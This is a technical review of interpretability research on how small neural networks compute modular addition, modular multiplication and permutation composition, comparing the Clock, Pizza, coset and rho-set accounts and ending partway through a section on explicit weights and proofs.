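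The material outside the key frequencies acts as noise on the test pairs. Some of it is probably left over from memorisation, which would not be expected to help on pairs outside the training set. Nanda and colleagues tracked the network during training and found that restricting it to the key frequencies improved its accuracy before weight decay had removed most of the memorised material. Some of the noise may also come from the neurons, which only approximate the products in the identities.

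Even small errors that average out to zero raise the loss, because the softmax exponentiates the logits, so raising a logit has a larger effect than lowering it by the same amount. An error that raises a wrong answer's logit by 2 makes that answer about 7.4 times as likely, while one that lowers it by 2 removes at most 86% of its probability. When both errors are equally common, wrong answers are on average almost four times as likely as they would be without them. Errors of that size would account for most of the improvement in the table, but they would never change an answer if the correct logit led by 15.

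The improvement supports the claim that the network's correct predictions come from the key frequencies. It also shows that the five-cosine formula is an idealised version of the network, since an exact copy would have the same loss. The other 5% of the variance in the logits is part of what the network computes, even though it makes the predictions slightly worse. All these losses are tiny, and the increase from replacing the fitted neurons is in the ninth decimal place.

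### How the network multiplies

The account is least complete at the step where the network multiplies. Nanda and Lieberum call the details "highly convoluted", and Nanda wrote in a later review of the work that they had not fully understood some of them.

Attention does part of the multiplication. At the equals sign, each head gives almost all its attention to a and b and only 0.1% to 0.4% to the equals sign itself. The weight on a is close to

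½ + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb),

where α and β are constants and w belongs to a single key frequency. This formula explains about 98% or 99% of the variance in every head. The head multiplies the weight on a by a vector that depends on a, and the weight on b by one that depends on b. If those vectors contain cos(wa) and cos(wb), multiplying out gives

½(cos wa + cos wb) + α(cos wa − cos wb)² + β(sin wa − sin wb)(cos wa − cos wb),

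and the squared bracket contains the product cos(wa)cos(wb).

Two of the heads work like this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two follow frequency 42, but their patterns are mirror images, so their weights on a add up to almost exactly 1. Together they just pass on the waves for a and b at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that the network uses these heads to enlarge them. If so, the neurons presumably do most of the multiplication at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

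Neurons that squared their inputs could multiply exactly, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. ReLU neurons can't square, but a pair of them can compute an absolute value, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The difference |x + y| − |x − y| always has the same sign as the product xy, but its size isn't proportional to the product's. With x = 0.5, the difference is 1.0 for both y = 0.8 and y = 0.6, although the product falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

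Many neurons can do better if their waves start at different points of the cycle. Pearce and colleagues gave a small network the circle coordinates of a and b modulo 67 and trained only the later weights. Five neurons were enough for perfect accuracy. Their input weights pointed in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and their output weights went round twice as fast. Pearce and colleagues proved that this arrangement gives the exact answer if the neurons square their inputs, but with ReLU the answer is only approximate. The network they had trained from scratch, without these coordinates, showed the same pattern at frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26.

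Later work gives the ReLU version more support. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers a network in which every neuron adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b at the same frequency, each with a random phase, and applies ReLU. The neuron's output weights are a cosine of c whose phase is the sum of the two input phases. The probability that such a network adds correctly tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the combined effect of such neurons as a majority vote for the right answer.

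Both results concern networks without attention, so they show that ReLU neurons can add this way, but not how the 2023 transformer divides the computation between its 512 neurons and its attention heads. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of the original account in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They explain the MLP as a form of numerical integration, but in networks that have constant attention and use the related Pizza algorithm.

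### The unfitted neurons and the other networks

Nobody has given a formula for the 79 neurons that did not fit a single frequency. They can't matter much outside the ten directions, because limiting all 512 neurons to those directions halved the loss. Their contribution within those directions is unknown. They may mix several frequencies or follow no simple rule. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a lone ReLU neuron trained on the whole addition table need not settle on one frequency.

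The detailed evidence also comes mainly from one network. Nanda and colleagues found the same method in four more networks, which they trained with the same design but different random starting weights. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network. Much as in the first network, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

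They then varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus. In 20 of the 21 networks that generalised with weight decay, cosines at the key frequencies explained between 84% and 99% of the variance in the logits. The exception, trained on 80% of the pairs, had only two key frequencies but was more than 99.95% accurate. Nanda and colleagues count it as a variation on the same algorithm, although the cosines explained only 63.9% of the variance in its logits.

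Another group of networks was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, instead of weight decay. Their embeddings were not sparse, and those with the lightest dropout used eight or nine frequencies. The formula explained 71% to 74% of the variance for these, at an accuracy of about 99.6%. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the networks needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation.

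## Modular arithmetic compared across many networks

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered adds by the Clock algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested whether other networks trained on modular addition also use it. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm when they held attention constant, giving every position the same weight. The weight on one input then can't depend on the other, so attention can add their embeddings but not multiply them.

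### The Pizza algorithm

Both algorithms start with a and b as points on a circle, at the angles wa and wb. The Pizza algorithm then averages the points:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The average lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from the centre. Its direction is w(a+b)/2, half the angle the network needs, or the opposite direction if cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative. The averages for pairs with the same sum therefore lie on a line through the centre. Doubling the angle gives w(a+b) in either case, because the half-turn between opposite directions becomes a full turn.

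ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If the average is at (x, y), the network can compute

α = |x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b))
β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| sin(w(a+b)).

It then scores each candidate c with α cos(wc) + β sin(wc), which is approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)). This is the Clock score multiplied by the length of the average.

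For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the average is (−0.562, −0.704), with length 0.90 and angle 231.4°. Doubling the angle gives 462.9°, which is equivalent to 102.9°, the angle for 2. The absolute values give α = −0.143 and β = 0.794, so the candidates 2, 1 and 3 score 0.81, 0.53 and 0.47, and the rest score below zero. The sum 1 + 1 is also 2, and its average is at 51.4°, opposite the average for 5 + 4.

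The algorithm fails when the two points are opposite each other, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. On a 12-hour clock face, the points for 1 and 7 have the same average as the points for 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but modulo 59 the worst pairs keep only 2.7% of the full signal. Other frequencies make up for this. For example, modulo 7, the average for 3 + 6 has a length of 0.22 at frequency 1 and 0.90 at frequency 2.

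### Telling the two apart

The correct answer's logit should not depend on a − b in the Clock algorithm, but in the Pizza algorithm it should shrink as the points for a and b move apart. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score called distance irrelevance, which divides the typical spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference by their spread over all pairs. The score was 0.17 in a network with constant attention and 0.85 in one with trained attention.

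A second score, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. The Pizza algorithm uses only their sum, so the responses should be the same. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with trained attention. But constant attention treats the two inputs alike, so we would expect high symmetry there whatever the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues use this score to rule out the Clock algorithm and treat distance irrelevance as the decisive score.

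They also removed everything from the embeddings except a single circle. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network got every sum wrong at certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99% of the variance in the remaining logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In the trained-attention network, accuracy after the same change did not depend on a − b.

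The constant-attention network had three main circles and three weaker ones, each at twice the frequency of a main circle. Points that are opposite on a main circle coincide at twice the frequency, so the extra circles are strongest where the main ones fail. The extra circles had little effect on the final network and gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they formed early in training and that weight decay later pruned them.

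### Attention, width and mixed networks

To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues blended constant and trained attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm, those with mostly trained attention learned the Clock algorithm, and the transition between them was sharp. Wider networks needed a larger share of trained attention to learn the Clock algorithm. They suggest that extra width makes the MLP more capable, while an attention weight remains a single number. Some networks had intermediate scores, possibly because some of their circles follow one algorithm and some the other.

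These comparisons leave out most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings circular enough to include. In others the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers did not explain. But the test for circularity required the main directions of variation in the embeddings to be almost pure waves, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction could fail it and still compute with waves.

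### Approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks implement the same algorithm when described more abstractly. The paper models this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem modulo a composite number into smaller ones. Suppose an answer modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, which allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and remainder 10 when divided by 13, which allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers.

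A neuron can use a wave to pick out a coset, such as all the numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 6. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value at any two numbers that are 6 apart, so it depends only on that remainder. The numbers modulo 67 can't be split into equal classes this way because 67 is prime, but a wave of frequency 11 still has nearly the same value at numbers 6 apart. Each step of 6 changes its angle by only 1/67 of a turn. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers spaced this way (…, −12, −6, 0, 6, 12, …) an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency gives high scores to the numbers in one approximate coset that contains the answer, and adding the scores from several frequencies singles out the answer.

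They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, all with equal strength, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 9.45 and the denominator is 2.45. The bound is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.4. Raising the probability to 0.99 requires eight. The number needed grows with the logarithm of n, so squaring the modulus about doubles it. The bound is conservative: with five frequencies and the same δ, it guarantees a lead of 0.5, whereas the five that Nanda and colleagues found would give 2.41 if they had equal strength.

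The formula shows that a few frequencies are enough, but not that training leads to so few, so McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained networks. In networks with learned embeddings, the number rose roughly with log n for both prime and composite moduli. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings used all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding embeddings or a second layer changes this.

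In networks of one to four layers, the input to a first-layer neuron could usually be described as one wave in a plus one wave in b. Replacing neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy at 100%, although later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b. Modulo 66, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, but they often learned only one of these, alongside others that give approximate cosets.

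### The geometry of the first layer

A second paper from largely the same group, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), directly disputes the distinction between Clock and Pizza. It compares the shapes that activations form in four network designs. Two are transformers, one with constant attention and one with trained attention. The other two have no attention and either add the embeddings of a and b or place them side by side.

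Suppose every neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) before its ReLU. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the sum equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ,

so the whole group of neurons depends only on the sum of the two points. Plotted for all pairs, these sums fill a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the two phases are independent, the group keeps both points separately and the plot is a torus, the surface of a ring. The Clock algorithm would instead give a circle, with one point for each value of a + b.

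Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They then trained 703 networks of each design, according to their appendix, and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. If the phases are equal, this maximum falls where the two points coincide. The maxima were at or near such places in both kinds of transformer and in the network that adds embeddings, but were widely spread in the network that places them side by side. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was about 0.2 from the side-by-side network.

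They conclude that the Clock algorithm does not arise naturally. Their theorem can't establish this alone, because it assumes that each neuron receives a sum of separate waves, which can never equal a wave in a + b. The conclusion depends on how well this assumption fits, and they report that some neurons in networks with trained attention do receive a wave in a + b. The two kinds of transformer also differed significantly on every measure. The gap in gradient symmetricity was 0.78, which they label a "very strong difference", although neither of the older scores separated every pair of networks. They trained on 90% of the input pairs, compared with 30% for Nanda and colleagues.

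### One algorithm or several

The agreement at the abstract level is a finding because networks of different designs and depths could have solved the task in unrelated ways, yet most of those examined use a few waves and add up the scores. The analogy with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is looser, because the theorem can't split a prime modulus and approximate cosets can be very large. For example, the frequency-11 wave modulo 67 is positive for 33 of the 67 numbers, so it excludes only about half of them. McCracken and colleagues call their algorithm a template that Clock and Pizza circuits can fill in differently, so Zhong and colleagues' distinction still holds at a more detailed level.

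Which level of description to use depends on what it has to predict. The template predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will use. The Pizza formula also predicts which sums the network will get wrong when only one circle is left. At this level, how much of the multiplication attention does before the MLP is still a factual question. The discs suggest that attention usually does little of it. Nanda and colleagues found heads that form products at two of their network's five frequencies, so a single network may do some of its multiplication in attention and some in the MLP.

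### Multiplication as addition

Early evidence that multiplication needs a different method depended on how the numbers were ordered. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained transformers to multiply modulo 97 and found that the embeddings used all frequencies about equally, instead of a few. They measured these frequencies with the numbers in their usual order, which has no special meaning for multiplication.

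Modulo a prime, some number g has powers that run through every nonzero number. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Angle on a circle of six | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |

Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 − 7 = 5. On a circle with 60° per exponent step, the same calculation is 120° + 180° = 300°. A network can therefore multiply with the mechanism it uses for addition if its embeddings place the numbers around the circle in order of their exponents.

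In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found this order in a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, using the design and training settings of Nanda and colleagues. With the numbers in their usual order, no frequency in the embeddings stood out, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its energy at one frequency. After Nguyen reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm, four frequencies stood out (2, 8, 47 and 56), and 496 neurons exceeded 85%. Three of the four frequencies divide 112, the number of points on the circle, and so give exact cosets. Frequency 56 alternates between +1 and −1, which separates the squares from the other numbers.

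The same structure appeared for ten primes, and for 113 it appeared in about 80% of runs with different random seeds. What the other runs learned is unknown, and Nguyen reports no ablations. An experiment by Furuta and colleagues gives some independent support. They froze the attention and MLP from a network trained on addition, put them in a new network, and trained only its embeddings and output weights on multiplication. The new network learned faster. Transfer from multiplication to addition also worked, but frozen embeddings did not transfer between the tasks. These results would be expected if the two tasks share a computation but arrange the numbers differently. The test is not entirely reliable, because the frozen parts of a subtraction network did not help even with subtraction.

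Discrete logarithms don't cover multiplication modulo a composite number, where multiplying by some numbers loses information. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 are both 12, so multiplication by 3 can't be undone. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that multiplies modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Within each class, one number acts as 1 and every number has an inverse. Modulo 15, for example, 6 acts as 1 in the class of 3, 6, 9 and 12. In that class, 3 and 12 are inverses because 3 × 12 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15.

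In the larger classes, fewer than half of the available frequencies accounted for at least 94% of the variation in the embeddings, except in one class that used four of seven. Waves based on the local inverses explained between 71% of the variance in the logits, for the largest class, which has 80 members, and 99%, for a class with two members. Chen and colleagues call their evidence only correlational, and their account does not extend to moduli divisible by a square, such as 12.

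### Recurrent and diffusion models

Fourier structure also appears in recurrent networks, which process the inputs quite differently. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained one to add modulo 113 and found six frequencies. The final hidden state contained the point for a + b at each frequency, with a relative error below 2%. Accuracy stayed above 99% when Rangamani removed any one frequency from the output weights, but fell to 87% without three of them and 28% without four. The analysis does not explain how the recurrent step multiplies.

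Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, studied a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. Letters stood for the numbers modulo 23, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum. With one fixed image per letter, the attention weights and the vectors they multiply each contained waves in a single input, at four frequencies. Products of these waves dominated the input to the MLP, before its nonlinearity, so attention did much of the multiplication, as in the Clock algorithm. With 256 images per letter, the model computed the sum early in denoising and used the later steps to refine the drawing.

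## Group composition: two readings of the same networks

Addition modulo 113 is a group operation. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into a third. The rule is associative, one element (the identity) leaves every other unchanged, and each element has an inverse that undoes it. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on several groups to find out whether networks learn similar algorithms for similar tasks. They concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on two of the same groups and concluded in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that it tracks which cosets elements belong to.

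### The six permutations of three objects

Three digits can describe a permutation of three objects by giving the new positions of the objects that start in positions 1, 2 and 3. The identity is 123. There are three swaps (213, 321 and 132) and two cycles (231 and 312). The product ab means "do b, then a". If a = 213 and b = 132, object 1 stays in position 1 under b and then moves to position 2 under a. Object 2 moves to position 3 and stays there, and object 3 moves to position 2 and then to position 1. So ab = 231. Reversing the order gives ba = 312, whereas the order makes no difference in modular addition.

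A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as 123 and 132, the two permutations that leave object 1 in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same element gives a coset. Multiplying this subgroup from the left sorts the six permutations into three cosets according to where they send object 1. Multiplying from the right sorts them according to which object ends up in position 1. The even permutations, 123, 231 and 312, which take an even number of swaps, form another subgroup. Its other coset contains the three swaps, which are odd.

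A representation assigns a matrix R(g) to each element g so that R(a)R(b) = R(ab). For permutations of three objects, the obvious choice is a 3 × 3 matrix with a 1 in column i and row j if object i moves to position j, and zeros elsewhere. All six of these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves 2 × 2 matrices that cannot be split further, so this representation is irreducible. If the objects are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the matrices for swaps reflect the triangle and those for cycles rotate it by 120° or 240°. The group's other two irreducible representations use single numbers. One assigns 1 to every element, and the other, the sign representation, assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.

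The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the two-dimensional representation, the character is 2 for the identity, 0 for a swap and −1 for a cycle.

### The trace algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues propose that a network looks up the matrices R(a) and R(b), multiplies them to get R(ab), and gives each candidate answer c the score

trace of R(a)R(b)R(c⁻¹) = trace of R(abc⁻¹).

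If c is correct, abc⁻¹ is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. With the triangle's corners at 0°, 120° and 240°, the product for a = 213 and b = 132 is (semicolons separate rows)

[−0.5, 0.87; 0.87, 0.5] · [1, 0; 0, −1] = [−0.5, −0.87; 0.87, −0.5],

which is a rotation by 120°, the matrix for 231. The candidate 231 then scores 2, the three swaps score 0, and 123 and 312 score −1.

The Clock algorithm for modular addition is the special case in which R(a) is a rotation by the angle wa and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)). Each key frequency is therefore an irreducible representation, and a network can add the scores from several representations just as it adds cosines from several frequencies.

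Most of the evidence comes from a network trained on S5, the group of permutations of five objects, which has 120 elements and therefore 14,400 possible pairs (a, b) to compose. The network has separate embeddings for a and b, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and an output matrix. S5 has six irreducible representations besides the one that assigns 1 to every element. They are the sign representation, two with four dimensions, two with five and one with six. The "standard" four-dimensional representation comes from the permutation matrices in the same way as the 2 × 2 matrices above.

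Chughtai and colleagues first compared the logits with the predicted traces. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard representation, 0.509 for the sign representation and zero for the rest. The standard and sign representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only this part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%.

The embedding weights could have varied in 120 independent directions but used only 17, which is the number of entries in a 4 × 4 matrix plus one for the sign. These directions also accounted for about 94% of the output matrix.

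In the hidden layer, 119 neurons used the standard representation, seven used the sign representation and two never fired. A linear change of basis recovered the matrix R(ab) from the neurons' activations almost exactly. However, terms in R(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the 119 standard-representation neurons, and most of the rest depended on a alone or b alone.

Ablations provided the last kind of evidence. Removing the standard R(ab) terms from the neurons raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 of random guessing, while removing the terms in R(a) and R(b) changed nothing. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices. They worked this step out explicitly only for one-dimensional representations.

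### Neurons that respond to cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the 720 permutations of six objects. When they plotted a neuron's pre-ReLU input from a, it took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. The same was true of its input from b.

The sign neurons show how this can be useful. Such a neuron might receive +1 if a is even and −1 if it is odd, and the reverse for b. If a and b are both even or both odd, the inputs cancel and ab is even. If a is even and b is odd, the inputs add up to 2 and the neuron fires, so ab must be odd.

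Other neurons do something similar with cosets of a subgroup that fixes one object. Consider a neuron that tests whether ab sends object 1 to position 2, again with three objects. Suppose b sends object 1 to position k, and a moves whatever is in position m to position 2. Then ab sends object 1 to position 2 exactly when k = m. The neuron assigns the values 2, 0 and −2 to positions 1, 2 and 3, and computes

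ReLU(value of m − value of k).

For a = 213 and b = 132, both k and m are 1, so the neuron outputs 0. If b were 213 instead, k would be 2 and the output would be 2 − 0 = 2. When the output is positive, ab cannot send object 1 to position 2, and the output weights lower the scores of the candidates that do. But the neuron also outputs 0 whenever the value of m is smaller than the value of k, so Stander and colleagues argue that the network needs more neurons with different values, such as one with the signs reversed.

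There are nine such tests, one for each object and position, and each permutation passes three of them. If a candidate loses a point for each test that it passes but ab fails, its score depends only on how many cosets it shares with ab, and only the correct answer, ab itself, shares all three.

More than 99.2% of the neurons in these networks had inputs at least somewhat concentrated on the cosets of a subgroup, and for most, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

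### Why the trace correlations could not decide

Counting shared cosets gives almost the same scores as taking traces. For ab = 231:

| Candidate c | Trace of R(abc⁻¹) | Cosets shared with ab |
|---|---|---|
| **231** | **2** | **3** |
| 213 | 0 | 1 |
| 321 | 0 | 1 |
| 132 | 0 | 1 |
| 123 | −1 | 0 |
| 312 | −1 | 0 |

The number of shared cosets is always the trace of the two-dimensional representation plus 1. Two permutations share a coset for every object they send to the same position, and the number of such objects is the trace of the 3 × 3 permutation matrix for abc⁻¹. The extra 1 comes from the direction (1, 1, 1), which the two-dimensional representation leaves out. The same relation holds for five objects and the standard representation. The logits of a network that only counted cosets would therefore correlate perfectly with the trace, even if the network never computed it.

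Most of the other evidence also fits both accounts. A function that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is a constant plus a combination of entries of the standard representation, so embeddings that store cosets will appear to store matrices. R(ab) can be recovered from the neurons under either account, because the answers to the nine tests are the nine entries of the permutation matrix for ab, and a linear change of basis turns them into R(ab). Ablating these directions would damage either mechanism. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that the network contains and depends on the quantities their algorithm predicts, but the other algorithm predicts the same quantities, so this evidence does not show which one the network uses.

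To separate the two readings, Stander and colleagues looked for observations that the trace algorithm does not predict. One is the distinct values for cosets. Another is that neurons tied to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.814, compared with about zero for neurons tied to different cosets of related subgroups. S5 also has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so cosets and representations cannot correspond one to one. Neurons for a particular subgroup used one of the two five-dimensional representations in some runs and the second in other runs, with the same behaviour.

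However, cosets do not fully explain the neurons either. Each neuron used only one representation, although a function that is constant on cosets can mix several. Stander and colleagues say they have no explanation for this.

### Combining the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both observations. It is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute among themselves, which they call a ρ-set (ρ is the usual symbol for a representation). In the triangle picture, the ρ-set is the three corners, since every reflection and rotation moves corners to corners. For the standard representation of S5, it is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

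R(a) moves one of these vectors, and a neuron's input from a is the moved vector's component along a fixed direction u. This input is a combination of the entries of R(a), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is also the same for all permutations that move that vector to the same place, and these permutations form a coset. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties must have this form.

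They also describe how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account did in full. The network has a neuron for every pair of vectors p and q in the set, all using the same direction u, and the score of candidate c is

−Σ pᵀR(c)q · ReLU(pᵀR(a)u − uᵀR(b)q),

where the sum runs over all pairs. A change of variables shows that this score depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c is correct. For the standard representation, Wu and colleagues prove that the correct answer always scores highest.

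With three objects and the values 2, 0 and −2, the formula describes the nine neurons of the earlier example. For a = 213 and b = 132, the scores are 0 for the correct answer 231, −2 for 213 and 132, and −4 for the other three, apart from a constant shared by all candidates. No step multiplies R(a) by R(b), but the scores correlate with the traces at 0.89.

The complete set of neurons also removes the need for partners with reversed signs. For each candidate, the positive and negative differences add to zero, so keeping only the positive ones gives exactly half the sum of the absolute values. This explains a result that Stander and colleagues had taken as evidence for cosets. When they replaced every ReLU with an absolute value, the loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. On Wu and colleagues' account, the replacement doubles the signal.

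The size of the ρ-set may also explain why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had expected this to depend on dimension, but the standard representation was much more common than the other four-dimensional one. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. The networks had 128 neurons available. The six-dimensional representation, which would need 400, never appeared in 50 runs, but some networks learned a five-dimensional representation that would need 144. If the account is right, those networks must have had an incomplete circuit.

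### Testing the account with a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested their account by turning it into a compact proof of accuracy. For each of 100 networks trained on S5, they built an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. Its logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so a single run is enough to find the correct answer's lead on every question. They then calculated the maximum amount by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than this maximum, the real network must also answer correctly.

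All 100 networks were essentially perfect when run on every question, a check that took 2.20 seconds on average. The proof took 0.75 seconds, not counting the time needed to find the ρ-sets, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but individual guarantees were split between near 100% and zero.

Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 networks did not fit the account. In some, the direction u varied between neurons, and these networks tended to have larger weights and a higher loss. In others, some of the vector pairs were missing. Among the 55 networks without either problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

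A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues concede that some of the proof's worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh, so this result does not refute the coset account. It does show that the account leaves much unspecified. A network's accuracy depends on how strongly each neuron responds across inputs, and this is not determined by the fact that the neuron outputs zero on one coset.

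Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to confirm the coset account, but on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, these networks have no exact cosets to use, but the interventions had similar effects.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 (%) | Accuracy modulo 53 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 99.55 |
| Exchange the embeddings of a and b | 1 | 3.85 |
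| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0 | 0.00 |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100 | 99.69 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100 | 99.88 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88 | 49.80 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98 | 83.17 |

These interventions could not distinguish a network that uses cosets from one that can't use them. Their results did little to support the coset account, though different results could have counted against it.

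### How universal the algorithm is

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which the circuits come from the same family but which ones a network learns is somewhat arbitrary. The results on S5 are evidence against strong universality. Across 50 runs that differed only in their random seed, most networks learned two representations, usually the sign and standard representations, but others learned more representations or different ones. The order in which they learned them also varied.

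Chughtai and colleagues support the weak form with results from seven groups and two architectures, in which the representations again explained most of the embeddings and output weights. But much of this is the same kind of evidence that failed to distinguish the trace explanation from the coset explanation on S5, so it supports the claim that the networks share a family of features more than the claim that they share an algorithm.

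All of Wu and colleagues' S5 networks had neurons that used a single representation and were constant on cosets, but only about half of the networks combined these neurons into the full circuit. The account failed for 48% of their networks on S4 (permutations of four objects) and 78% on A5 (the even permutations of five). They only speculate that a similar algorithm applies to groups whose irreducible representations need complex numbers. They regard modular addition as a different case because networks trained on it can replace the sum over pairs with a simpler sum over single phases.

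McCracken and colleagues argue instead that approximate cosets connect modular addition with permutations, and they present universality across all groups as a hypothesis to test. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the question with theorems about what training produces. The disagreement is partly about how much detail two networks must share to count as using the same algorithm, but it is also partly empirical, because Wu and colleagues could not explain some of the networks.

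## What can be proved: exact weights, margins and guarantees

Researchers have proved three kinds of result about networks that perform addition or compose permutations. They have written down weights that solve a task, shown that training favours such weights under certain conditions, and calculated guarantees for individual trained networks. A result of one kind implies little about the others. For instance, training may never produce the weights someone has written down, even if they solve the task perfectly.

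### Weights written down in advance

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave explicit weights for a network that adds modulo p. The network has one hidden layer and no attention, and its neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron has a frequency k, with w = 2πk/p as before, and two phases, φ and ψ, which shift its waves. Its input is cos A + cos B, where A = wa + φ and B = wb + ψ. Squaring gives

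(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

Only cos(A + B) contains the sum a + b. The neuron's output weight for the candidate c is cos(wc + φ + ψ), so its output phase is the sum of its input phases. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of their difference plus half the cosine of their sum, so the useful term becomes

cos(A + B) · cos(wc + φ + ψ) = ½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½cos(w(a+b+c) + 2φ + 2ψ).

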